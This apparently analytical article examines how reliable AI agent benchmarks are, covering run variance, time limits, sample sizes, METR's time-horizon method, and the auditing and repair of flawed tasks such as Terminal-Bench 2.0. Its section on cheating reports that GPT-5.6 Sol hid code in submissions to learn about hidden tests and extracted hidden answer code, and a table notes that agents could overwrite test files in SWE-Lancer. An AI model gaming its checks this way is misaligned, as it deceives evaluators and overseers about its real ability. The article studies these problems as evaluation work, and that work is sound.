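Clearer instructions made more tasks solvable, but most of the variation between runs remained, so ambiguous tasks do not fully explain the inconsistency. GPT-5's pass@1 also rose, from 57.6 to 68.1 per cent, so the gap between its pass@1 and its pass^3 shrank only from 12.2 to 10.5 points. Claude's gap fell from 9.0 to 5.8 points and Kimi's grew. The rewritten instructions may have made some tasks easier as well as clearer, so the gain is an upper estimate of the effect of ambiguity.

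### Variance between tasks and between runs

The framework by Milletarì and Kundu describes how these two kinds of variation affect the uncertainty of a score. With M tasks and N runs of each, the variance of the average score is

[τ² + E(ρ(1 − ρ)) / N] / M

Here τ² is the variance of the true success rates between tasks, and E(ρ(1 − ρ)) is the average variance between runs of the same task. Adding runs shrinks only the part that is divided by N, while adding tasks shrinks both parts.

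Milletarì and Kundu illustrate the formula with 20 simulated tasks that vary widely in difficulty and 20 runs of each. The average score was 48 per cent, with a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would give 2.5 points, about a third of the correct value, because it ignores that 20 attempts at one task provide little information about other tasks.

For the agent with five impossible tasks in 100, the standard error in estimating how it would do on other tasks of the same kind is 2.4 points with one run per task and 2.2 points with eight. Adding any number of runs would reduce it only slightly further. For an evaluator who only wants to know the agent's average on these 100 tasks, the standard error is 1.0 point with one run per task and 0.3 with eight.

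Evaluators also can't find the cause of failures by assigning variance between tasks to the benchmark and variance between runs to the agent. Milletarì and Kundu define a task's success rate for a given agent and a given grader, so the rate already includes the effect of grader faults. In the example, all the variance between tasks comes from the benchmark's impossible tasks, and all the variance between runs comes from the agent. In the pylint case, however, a strict test creates variance between runs even though the agent's work is always correct.

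The formula also assumes that runs of the same task are independent. Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models in 23,392 runs, with three repeats per task, and report systematic departures from pass^k = p^k, the value expected if runs are independent and have the same success rate. Averaging over easy and hard tasks can produce part of such a departure even when runs are independent, as in the tau-bench example. But runs that share conditions can also be dependent. If all 20 attempts at a task run in the same hour on an overloaded server, the agent may fail them all and appear to lack a skill.

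### Test machines and time limits

Agent benchmarks are particularly exposed to such conditions because the agent runs real programs on a real machine. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) showed that the setup of the test machines can by itself shift coding scores, as *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out. The company Z.ai measured a 5.5-point shift in Claude Opus 4.5's score after it corrected the environments of Terminal-Bench 2.0's tasks and left the instructions unchanged. Near the top of the scale, most leading agents are separated by less than that.

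Terminal-Bench's task writers set limits on memory, processors and time based on what they had needed themselves. Buchanan and colleagues found tasks in which even the reference solution reached the memory or disk limit, and the services that run the containers differ in how strictly they enforce these limits. An agent doing identical work could therefore pass on one service and fail on another. To reduce this effect, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 with the specified resources guaranteed and up to three times as much available, and spread 5 to 15 attempts per task over several batches. Other companies may choose differently, so published scores are not strictly comparable between companies.

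Time limits have a larger effect. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a version with repaired tasks, ran out of time. The share was 68 per cent for agents using Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, and 18 per cent for those using Google's Gemini CLI, although the two groups contained different models. Timeouts were most common among the weakest agents, so the share is probably lower for agents near the top.

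The harness comparison gives the clearest evidence of how the time limit affects scores. With the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than in Terminus-2, a simpler harness built for Terminal-Bench. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, most of the gap closed. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, it fell from 30 points to 5. The agents in Terminus-2 could do most of the same tasks but took longer, so the original gap was mostly a difference in speed, not ability.

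Except for the small Qwen models, few timeouts remained at 32 times the standard time limit, yet many tasks were still unsolved. The time limit can't explain those failures, but a strict test or a broken task could.

A tight time limit can also make a steady agent look erratic. If an agent does a task correctly every time but takes between 12 and 18 minutes, some of its runs will fail under a 15-minute limit. On a slower server, all of them might fail, and the task would move from the sometimes-passed group to the never-passed group even though the agent hadn't changed.

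### When a timeout is a real failure

Whether a timeout should count against the agent depends on the job the benchmark represents. A customer waiting in a chat for a refund will leave after a few minutes, so an agent that needs half an hour has failed even if the refund is correct. But a shop's monthly report can take 20 minutes instead of 15 without anyone noticing. Most Terminal-Bench limits are like the report's, since they reflect the task authors' estimates rather than a user's deadline. Buchanan and colleagues call a fixed limit an arbitrary operating point and recommend testing how much the results depend on it.

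The reason an attempt timed out also matters. The WorkArena agent that clicked the same button 27 times would not have finished with more time. Getting stuck in a loop like that is a real fault, and a longer limit only makes the run more expensive. Other agents time out while still making progress, or because they lost ten minutes to a slow package download. Rerunning the timed-out attempts with a longer limit separates these cases better than repeating them under the old one, because an agent that fails every run with a 15-minute limit and passes every run with a 30-minute limit is slow but reliable.

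If a 15-minute time limit is made 32 times as long, an agent that uses all of it takes eight hours. A company that pays for computing by the hour may still reasonably treat that as a failure.

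## Saturation, sample size and time horizons

An agent that sometimes fails can still get a perfect score, even on a benchmark with sound tasks, an accurate grader and generous time limits. If an agent fails a share f of a certain kind of job, the probability that it passes all n independent trials of that kind is (1 − f)^n. An agent with a failure rate of 3 per cent would pass 89 tasks in a row about one time in 15.

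The 95 per cent upper bound after a perfect score is the failure rate at which a perfect score would happen only 5 per cent of the time. For small f it is

f ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that an agent succeeds at least 99 per cent of the time, an evaluator needs about 300 trials without a failure, and to show 99.9 per cent about 3,000. If the agent fails once, these numbers rise to about 470 and 4,700.

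The table shows how high the failure rate could still be after a perfect score with one attempt per task, and how many failures that would mean for a company that gives the agent 1,000 jobs a week.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per week at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench, airline tasks | 50 | 5.8% | 58 |
| Terminal-Bench | 89 | 3.3% | 33 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 2.6% | 26 |
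| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 0.6% | 6 |
| Thinkingbox | 507 | 0.6% | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks | 731 | 0.4% | 4 |

On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, a perfect score of 39 out of 39 is consistent with a true failure rate as high as 7.4 per cent. Only the three largest benchmarks in the table have enough tasks to support a claim of 99 per cent reliability, and none has nearly enough to support 99.9 per cent. OpenAI's audits found many flawed tasks in two of the three, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.

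The calculation also holds only if the grader makes no mistakes. If a grader rejects 1 per cent of correct work, an agent that never fails has only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record over 300 trials. Errors in the agent's favour are harder to notice. If a grader catches only one real failure in three, as some of Li's AI judges did with coding agents, the bound on the real failure rate after 300 recorded passes is 3 per cent instead of 1.

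### Repeated runs and new tasks

Counting repeated runs of the same task as separate trials can make an agent look more reliable than it is. Five runs of each of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks would count as 445 trials, and a perfect record would seem to put the failure rate below 0.7 per cent. But suppose that 2 per cent of a shop's jobs are refunds in a foreign currency, and the agent gets those wrong every time. If the 89 tasks were a random sample of the shop's jobs, there would be a 17 per cent chance that none of them was such a refund. Repeating the tasks doesn't change that chance, so the agent could complete all 445 runs without an error and still fail 2 per cent of the shop's jobs, about three times the supposed limit.

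Real agents fail consistently on some tasks as well as at random, so the safe sample size for a claim about new work is the number of different tasks. Even that is optimistic for most benchmarks, because their creators pick tasks that are interesting or easy to grade instead of sampling them from actual work.

Comparing strong agents also takes many tasks. An evaluator needs about 280 tasks to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between true success rates of 95 and 99 per cent, and about 1,100 to have the same chance of separating 99 from 99.9 per cent. These figures treat the two agents' results as independent, so they are somewhat too high if both agents tend to fail on the same tasks.

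A few missing tasks can also shift a score by a large part of the gap between two agents. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its new model leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work that gives partial credit. The OpenAI model's score covers all 122 tasks, but Fable's covers only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine that used a fallback model. If Fable would have averaged 30 points higher or lower on those nine tasks than on the others, including them would move its overall score by 2.2 points, or 40 per cent of the lead.

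### How METR measures a time horizon

METR avoids part of the saturation problem by measuring an agent's time horizon instead of the share of a fixed task set it passes. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours is predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the agent usually finishes much faster.

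According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Contractors with an average of about five years' experience attempt them under time pressure, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1. For 29 per cent of them, METR has no valid measured time and uses an expert's estimate instead.

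The agent then attempts each task about six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and s is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On a logarithmic time scale the curve is S-shaped, falling from near 100 per cent for very short tasks to near zero for very long ones. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/s). For 80 per cent, METR's other published level, this is h × (1/4)^(1/s).

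An agent's success rate can vary widely among tasks close in length to its 50 per cent horizon. METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours. The agent always passed about a third of them, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Similar tasks also overlap in what they test. Nguyen and Fithian count 79 families among METR's 228 tasks, and METR gives each task in a large family less weight. A perfect score on the whole suite would put the failure rate below 1.3 per cent if all the tasks were independent, but only below 3.7 per cent if each family counted as one task.

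### Why horizons at 99 per cent are fragile

The 50 per cent horizon is the wrong measure for a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised. In a January note for METR (2026), a researcher who co-wrote the original time-horizon paper points out that some jobs need a success rate of 98 per cent or more to be worth automating. The formula also gives a 99 per cent horizon, but the result depends heavily on the slope. The table shows two agents with the same 50 per cent horizon of eight hours.

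| Success rate | Horizon if s = 1 | Horizon if s = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours | 66 minutes |
| 90% | 53 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 4.8 minutes | 41 seconds |
| 99.9% | 29 seconds | 1.5 seconds |

The change in slope doesn't move the 50 per cent horizon at all, but it shortens the 99 per cent horizon to a seventh.

METR's data don't determine the slope precisely enough, partly because a few failures on very easy tasks have a large effect on it. The fitting method penalises the curve for each result by the negative logarithm of the probability the curve gave to that result. The penalty for a failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9 per cent is therefore ten times as large as for a failure on a task with a predicted rate of 50 per cent. Failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which lowers the predicted success rate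 on short tasks and raises it on very long ones.

A METR researcher tested this effect with Claude Opus 4.6 in a March note on modelling choices (METR, 2026). The model's 50 per cent horizon was 12 hours and its 80 per cent horizon about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6 and a 99 per cent horizon of about 20 seconds. The researcher then changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success and refitted the curve. Although this change improved the agent's record, its 50 per cent horizon fell to nine hours. Its 80 per cent horizon almost doubled to just over two hours, and the same formula gives a 99 per cent horizon of roughly four minutes, about twelve times as long as before.

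The 20-second figure is more accurate if Opus 4.6 really failed those easy tasks, and the four-minute figure is more accurate if the tasks or their graders were at fault. The researcher didn't establish which. One of the alternative curves in the note has a ceiling of 99.5 per cent, to allow for an occasional failure on even the easiest task. It predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the curve without a ceiling, so METR's data can't show whether an agent has a small, permanent failure rate on easy work. The curve with the ceiling has no 99.9 per cent horizon, because it never reaches that success rate.

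Nguyen and Fithian found another problem in the same range. They replaced the straight-line relation between task difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which predicted results on held-out tasks better. Difficulty for the AI models hardly changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. An agent's success rate is therefore nearly the same across that stretch, so if it is close to 99 per cent, a tiny change could move the 99 per cent horizon from two minutes to 30.

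### What two flawed tasks in a hundred do

If 2 per cent of the tasks at every length reject all correct work, the agent's success rate at each length is 98 per cent of what it would otherwise be. For the agent with a slope of 1 and an eight-hour horizon, the 50 per cent horizon falls only to 7 hours 41 minutes and the 80 per cent horizon from 120 to 108 minutes, but the 95 per cent horizon falls from 25 to 15 minutes. There is no longer a 99 per cent horizon, because the agent's success rate never exceeds 98 per cent, however short the task.

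According to METR's January note, if a benchmark saturates at 98 per cent because some tasks are broken or unfair, the estimated 99 per cent horizon of every model could be zero. The note estimates that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1 per cent of them broken. The figure of 300 matches the rule of three. If each band covered a doubling in length, the range from one second to 20 hours would need 16 bands and almost 5,000 tasks, more than 20 times the size of METR's suite. A perfect score on the 66 shortest tasks in the present suite, which form one set, would only show that the failure rate is below 4.4 per cent.

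METR's usual curve wouldn't show a zero in such a case. Its formula forces the success rate towards 100 per cent as tasks get shorter, so the flawed tasks would make the fitted curve shallower. The curve would then give a short 99 per cent horizon that looks like a measurement but partly reflects the flaws.

METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent time horizon. It explains on its time-horizon page that measuring one would require very short tasks, which are harder to design and to time people on, and that the result would be much more sensitive to methodological choices and broken tasks. It still expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have done so.

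Some evidence supports that expectation. If every agent has the same slope, all horizons grow by the same factor. In the March note, a curve with one slope for all agents predicted unseen results best, and Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope worked better than separate ones. But the 50 and 80 per cent horizons come from the same two-parameter curve and, according to the January note, aren't fully independent estimates. Even if the trend is right, the level remains unknown, so a company can't tell from a doubling time whether it can leave an agent alone with five-minute jobs or only with 40-second ones.

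### The upper end of the suite

METR's task suite has too few difficult tasks to measure the best agents well. In *How to game the METR plot*, a critic counted just 14 tasks of one to four hours in the original suite, although the best agents of 2025 had time horizons in that range. METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, which raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 have measured human times. In a progress report the following month, METR (2026) already described the expanded suite as "nearly saturated".

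Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30. METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with a 95 per cent interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The upper end of that interval is far beyond the longest task, so it is extrapolated from the fitted curve rather than measured on tasks of that length. If an agent passed every task, the best-fitting horizon would be infinite.

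With so few long tasks, a handful of results can change an estimate a lot. When METR left out the tasks with public instructions and solutions, Opus 4.6's 50 per cent horizon dropped by 40 per cent, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 had improved sharply over its predecessor. The pass rate rose from zero to 100 per cent on one task and from 25 to 100 per cent on another. Contamination could explain these gains, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The March note's author thinks the model is probably just good at this type of task.

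A mistake in the fitting software had a smaller effect. Until 3 March 2026, the software penalised steep slopes, so every fitted curve was slightly too shallow. Strong agents have most of their results on tasks shorter than their horizon, so a shallower curve reaches 50 per cent at a longer task length. The correction cut recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent. Other reasonable curves would lower them by up to 35 per cent and raise some 80 per cent horizons by as much as 100 per cent.

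The human times are also uncertain. The March note estimates that 80 per cent of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are the most likely to have had their length overestimated, and one tentative correction lowers the best agents' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent.

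Correcting for failed human attempts has the opposite effect. METR averages only the successful attempts, although a failed attempt suggests that the task takes longer than the person spent on it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The same analysis found that a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by up to a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, since an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor leaves their growth rate unchanged.

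The uncertainty matters most for comparisons between individual models. Another critique, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, objects that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet, the newer model, was obviously more capable. The overlap exaggerates the problem a little. Two agents that attempt the same tasks tend to find the same ones hard, so the error in their difference is smaller than the separate intervals suggest. The January note makes this point too, but its author still sees little sense in asking whether a model is 10 or 20 per cent ahead of the previous best.

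### When the agent cheats

The June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a grading decision can matter on a saturated suite. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment, or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a hidden test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

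METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to catch such runs, and several people review the flagged runs before it changes any score. By default, it counts a cheating attempt as a failure.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
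| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. The interval in the middle row extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as successes would credit the agent with false passes. METR's rule of counting them as failures suits a company that wants to leave the agent unsupervised, because an agent that games its checks hasn't done the job. As a measure of capability, 11.3 hours may be too low, since an agent that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. METR adds that the wording of the prompts and task instructions can influence how often a model cheats.

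METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Its conclusion that the model was not far beyond the state of the art relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a longer suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a news report that agents such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length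 of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

A work week is longer than any task in the earlier suite, so METR can use the new tasks to measure stronger agents. They help little in measuring high reliability, which requires hundreds of short tasks with almost no flaws. Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. One human attempt at each of 300 40-hour tasks would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work.

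In one of the open-ended tasks, agents had to design new AI evaluations. METR staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. A program can't make that judgement, so the result depends on how consistently a small group of experts would score the same design twice.

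## Finding and repairing flawed tasks

A benchmark can measure the last few per cent of reliability only after someone has found and fixed most of its flawed tasks. Careful human review, such as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, is expensive, so auditors use cheaper methods to choose which tasks people should read. Each method misses certain kinds of flaws.

### Comparing the results of several models

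Auditors can run several strong models on every task and inspect the tasks where results differ. If four agents pass and a fifth fails, either the fifth made a mistake or the grader rejected a correct solution, and a reviewer can usually tell which. Vendrow and colleagues similarly cleaned the fifteen older tests by reviewing questions that strong models got wrong.

Checking only the tasks on which models disagree misses flawed tasks that they all pass or all fail. A task that no agent passes may be impossible, so auditors should check those too. Tasks that every agent passes are harder to audit because they make up most of the benchmark when scores are near the top of the scale. Most of these passes are deserved, but some come from weak tests or leaked answers.

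Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, recommend looking for suspicious patterns in trial runs. Easy tasks that agents always fail may be impossible, and a task may contain a shortcut if agents pass it but fail easier ones. They found a shortcut this way in CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents attack vulnerable websites. One kind of attack makes a website contact a forbidden server. Agents succeeded at it every time because they could contact the server directly, without attacking the website. After the researchers blocked this route, success rates fell by 10 per cent.

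### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues' main product is the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of questions for people who build or use agent benchmarks. They drew it from their own experience, published reports of flaws, and 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies used between January 2024 and March 2025. One part covers the tasks, including whether leftovers from an earlier task can affect the next one, whether the agent can reach the answers, and whether an automatic run of the reference solution shows that the task is solvable. Another covers grading, including whether a text comparison accepts equivalent wording and whether an agent can pass by listing every possible answer. The last part covers whether the benchmark's creators report its weaknesses and the uncertainty of its scores.

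The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found flawed tasks in seven, flawed grading in seven and incomplete reporting in all ten. They then ran experiments to measure the effect of the new flaws they had found. The table also includes CVE-Bench, which some of the researchers had built and which they repaired with the checklist.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
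| tau-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes whenever the right response is to refuse | An idle agent scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs) | Agents can overwrite the test files | A cheating agent can score 100% |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | Tests vary the input's values but not its shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench | A "sleep" command in the database log counts as an attack even if the database never ran it | 32.5 points too high |
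| WebArena | Text matching ignores irrelevant additions, and an AI judge accepts some empty answers | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after release and broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

Five of these six flaws raise scores, but the figures for tau-bench and SWE-Lancer are the scores an idle or cheating agent could get, not the error in an honest agent's score. In 38 per cent of tau-bench's airline tasks, the customer asks for something the airline's rules forbid, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that looks up the rules and refuses deserves its pass, but the pass is weak evidence of ability because an agent that never replies also gets one. The OSWorld figure of 28 points represents 13 broken tasks out of 46, and is the most that those tasks could lower any agent's score.

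Reviewers using a checklist still have to answer its questions for each of several hundred tasks. Zhu and colleagues add that their list may not be exhaustive and that their findings hold only for the benchmark versions they examined. Flaws can also get past such checks. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 team had people and language models review the tasks and also tested them for exploits. Yet within months of release, according to Buchanan and colleagues, the benchmark's public issue trackers contained more than 50 open reports of defects.

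Running the reference solution is one of the most useful items on the checklist, but it shows only that one solution works in the current environment. It can't reveal that a test is too strict. The pylint task from SWE-bench Verified passes this check even though its tests are unfair.

### Reading task files and run logs

AI agents can now do much of the reading needed to find flawed tasks. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, built Auto Benchmark Audit, in which one agent collects the files for every task and another looks for faults in the instruction, the environment and the grading. The second agent must cite a file as evidence for each fault and suggest a repair. To rate a fault, it estimates whether most of five experienced developers, given only the instruction, could reliably write a solution that the tests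 accept. If they could, the task is sound, however hard the work may be. A fault is minor if developers could work out what is missing with some research, and major if they could hardly work out what the task requires.

The auditor examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks using only the task files. Many of the benchmarks were question sets with no agent involved. It reported a major fault in 25.7 per cent of the tasks and only minor faults in another 15.1 per cent. It flagged 227 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, between OpenAI's two counts of 200 and 249, but rated the faults as major in only 85 of them. It flagged 57 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, fewer than the 82 that OpenAI's engineers found among the 138 they examined.

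Run logs can reveal faults that the task files don't, such as a package that no longer downloads or a test that rejects a working solution. Wang and colleagues repeated the audit on eight benchmarks and also let the auditor read logs of earlier attempts. The auditor then found major faults in 8.5 per cent more tasks. On average, the auditor without logs had rated only 53 per cent of these faults as major. Leaked tests and vague task descriptions were easier to find in the files, so the files and logs are both useful.

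Logs can also miss flaws. If a test would reject a correct but unusual solution, the logs won't show this until an agent has written one. An auditor that sees which attempts failed may also be biased towards blaming the benchmark for every failure. Wang and colleagues looked for this bias and found that the auditor also flagged many tasks that agents had passed, and on some benchmarks it flagged more of these with logs than without. Failures alone therefore don't explain the extra flags, though the test can't show whether the flags on failed tasks are correct.

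### How accurate AI auditors are

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a simpler auditor called BenchGuard. It gives a language model the instruction, reference solution, grading script and environment settings in a single prompt and asks it to look for contradictions between them. The model reads the reference solution but does not run it. In one task from ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis, the instruction named a file of heart recordings sampled at 1,000 hertz, but the reference solution read a different file sampled at 100 hertz. In another, the instruction specified chemical formulas in a standard notation, but the grader searched for drug names. Human reviewers had missed both faults in several rounds of review.

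Measuring an auditor's accuracy requires a list of known faults that it did not help to compile. Tu and colleagues based their list on BixBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Experts had independently reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17, and Tu and colleagues divided these revisions into 24 faults. Wang and colleagues tested their auditor on the same list and on 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 had proposed to fix. The table counts only exact matches, in which the auditor identified the same cause as the human reviewers.

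| Auditor | List of known faults | Known faults found | Auditor's reports that matched a known fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchGuard, Claude Opus 4.6 | BixBench, 24 faults | 54% | 39% |
| BenchGuard, five models combined | BixBench, 24 faults | 83% | not measured |
| Auto Benchmark Audit, Claude Opus 4.6 | BixBench, 24 faults | 63% | 50% |
| Auto Benchmark Audit, Claude Opus 4.6 with logs | Terminal-Bench 2.0, 21 faults | 67% | 58% |

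The last column understates the auditors' accuracy, because a report that matches nothing on the list may describe a fault that people missed. In one BixBench task, the reference solution dropped two samples that the instruction never mentioned. All five models flagged this, but the experts had not. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of 56 major faults reported from files alone and fully confirmed 73 per cent. They fully confirmed 92 per cent of 25 major faults reported with logs on SWE-bench Verified. They were judging their own tool, which may have made them generous.

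BenchGuard also found 83 per cent of the 12 known faults in ScienceAgentBench with a single model. That result is weak evidence of what it misses, because Tu and colleagues had found those faults through their own auditing, and the benchmark's authors then confirmed them.

Five models together found many more faults than one model, and running them cost about 14 dollars for 50 tasks. They also produced 383 reports, many of them duplicates, which people had to sort.

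The faults that remain after an audit matter most when scores are high. Suppose 25 tasks in a 500-task benchmark reject all correct work, so the score ceiling is 95 per cent. An audit that finds and repairs two thirds of them leaves about eight, which raises the ceiling to 98.3 per cent. Repairing 83 per cent leaves about four and raises it to 99.2 per cent. Even then, an agent with a true success rate of 99.9 per cent would have most of its recorded failures on flawed tasks.

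### The repair of Terminal-Bench 2.0

Buchanan and colleagues turned Terminal-Bench 2.0 into version 2.1 with a workflow that combines these methods. For each task it has four steps.

1. An agent collects the task's files, logs of earlier attempts and complaints that users have posted online. It doesn't judge them.
2. An auditing agent labels the task as sound or assigns it a type of defect, cites the evidence and drafts a repair.
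3. A verifying agent runs the reference solution, challenges the label and checks whether the repair would fix the underlying fault. The researchers added this step because auditors alone did not reliably notice when a task had stopped working since its release.
4. A human maintainer accepts, changes or rejects the repair. The agents can propose changes but can't make them.

The final list contained 28 defective tasks out of 89. Earlier audits and public reports had already identified about half of them, including 11 that the company Z.ai had corrected in its own version, and the workflow added the rest. In 57 per cent of the 28 tasks, the instruction did not match the tests. In 43 per cent, something outside the task had changed after release, which the researchers call drift. In 29 per cent, the environment caused the problem, usually because it had too little memory, processing power or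 time. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some tasks had more than one kind of defect.

Drift can come from any outside resource that a task uses. In a protein-design task, an online database began returning a placeholder for part of a protein sequence, and the reference solution stopped working. Another task depended on a YouTube video staying available, so the maintainers stored a copy with the task. Where they could not remove an outside dependency, they pinned its version.

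The workflow's labels were fairly consistent. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 assigned the same main label to most of the 89 tasks, with a kappa of 0.80. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Cheaper models agreed less on whether a task had any defect (0.55 to 0.77) and much less on whether it had drift (0.21 to 0.41). Running the reference solution is a better test for drift, because the drift in these tasks had broken the reference solution or its grading.

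Agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct. The maintainers eventually repaired 28 tasks. The workflow had flagged 71 per cent of them (its recall), and 57 per cent of the tasks it flagged were repaired (its precision). These figures are consistent with 35 flagged tasks, 20 of which were repaired. The workflow had helped to choose which tasks to repair, so the comparison is not independent and probably overstates the workflow's accuracy.

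A fairer test used Harbor-Index, a collection of tasks from 29 other benchmarks. The collection's team read all 34 tasks in a random sample, whether or not the workflow had flagged them, and confirmed 12 of its 14 flags. They also found defects it had missed, including a wrong reference answer, a grader that gave different verdicts on the same work, and a question with two plausible answers. The workflow also missed two errors in shared grading code that affected 13 tasks. Finding such defects may take an expert in the subject or several runs of the grader.

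### What the repairs changed

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. Scores changed by up to 12 points, and agents moved by up to three places on the leaderboard. But the overall order stayed nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order) and a 95 per cent interval from 0.881 to 0.979. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most relative to the general trend and climbed three places.

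They also published the average pass rate across agents for each repaired task. It rose on 17 tasks, fell on 10 and stayed the same on one. Grouping the tasks by defect shows which kinds of repair made a difference.

| Defect | Tasks | Average pass rate before | Average pass rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and tests disagree, with or without other defects | 16 | 29% | 54% |
| Environment only | 4 | 36% | 41% |
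| Drift only | 8 | 45% | 40% |

Nearly all the gain came from tasks in which the instruction and the tests disagreed. Five of these tasks accounted for about 63 per cent of the total change on repaired tasks, counting rises and falls alike. One requires a single file that works as a program in both C and Python. The old test also required the folder to contain nothing else, a rule missing from the instruction, so an agent that left a compiled copy of its program there failed. The pass rate rose from 5 to 80 per cent after the maintainers changed the test. In another task, the instruction described one format for passing settings to the agent's program, and the test used a different one. No agent passed that task before the repair, and 53 per cent of attempts succeeded afterwards.

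Repairing drift brought agents no such gains, probably because most of it had broken the reference solution, and an agent could often find another way to do the task. Agents won't have that option on every benchmark, since drift made OSWorld's Chrome tasks impossible to pass. On Terminal-Bench, running the reference solution reliably detected the defects that lowered agents' scores least, but it missed the mismatched tests that lowered them most, because the reference solution passes those tests.

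The two weakest agents, which had scored below 40 per cent, lost points. Nineteen of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, so these agents had rarely produced correct work that the old tests rejected. But they could still lose passes they had not earned. In one task about formatting a document, a fault in the environment had left the grader without the correct answer to compare against, so it accepted wrong work. The pass rate on that task fell from 53 to 37 per cent. Most of the other falls were five points or less and may be due to chance.

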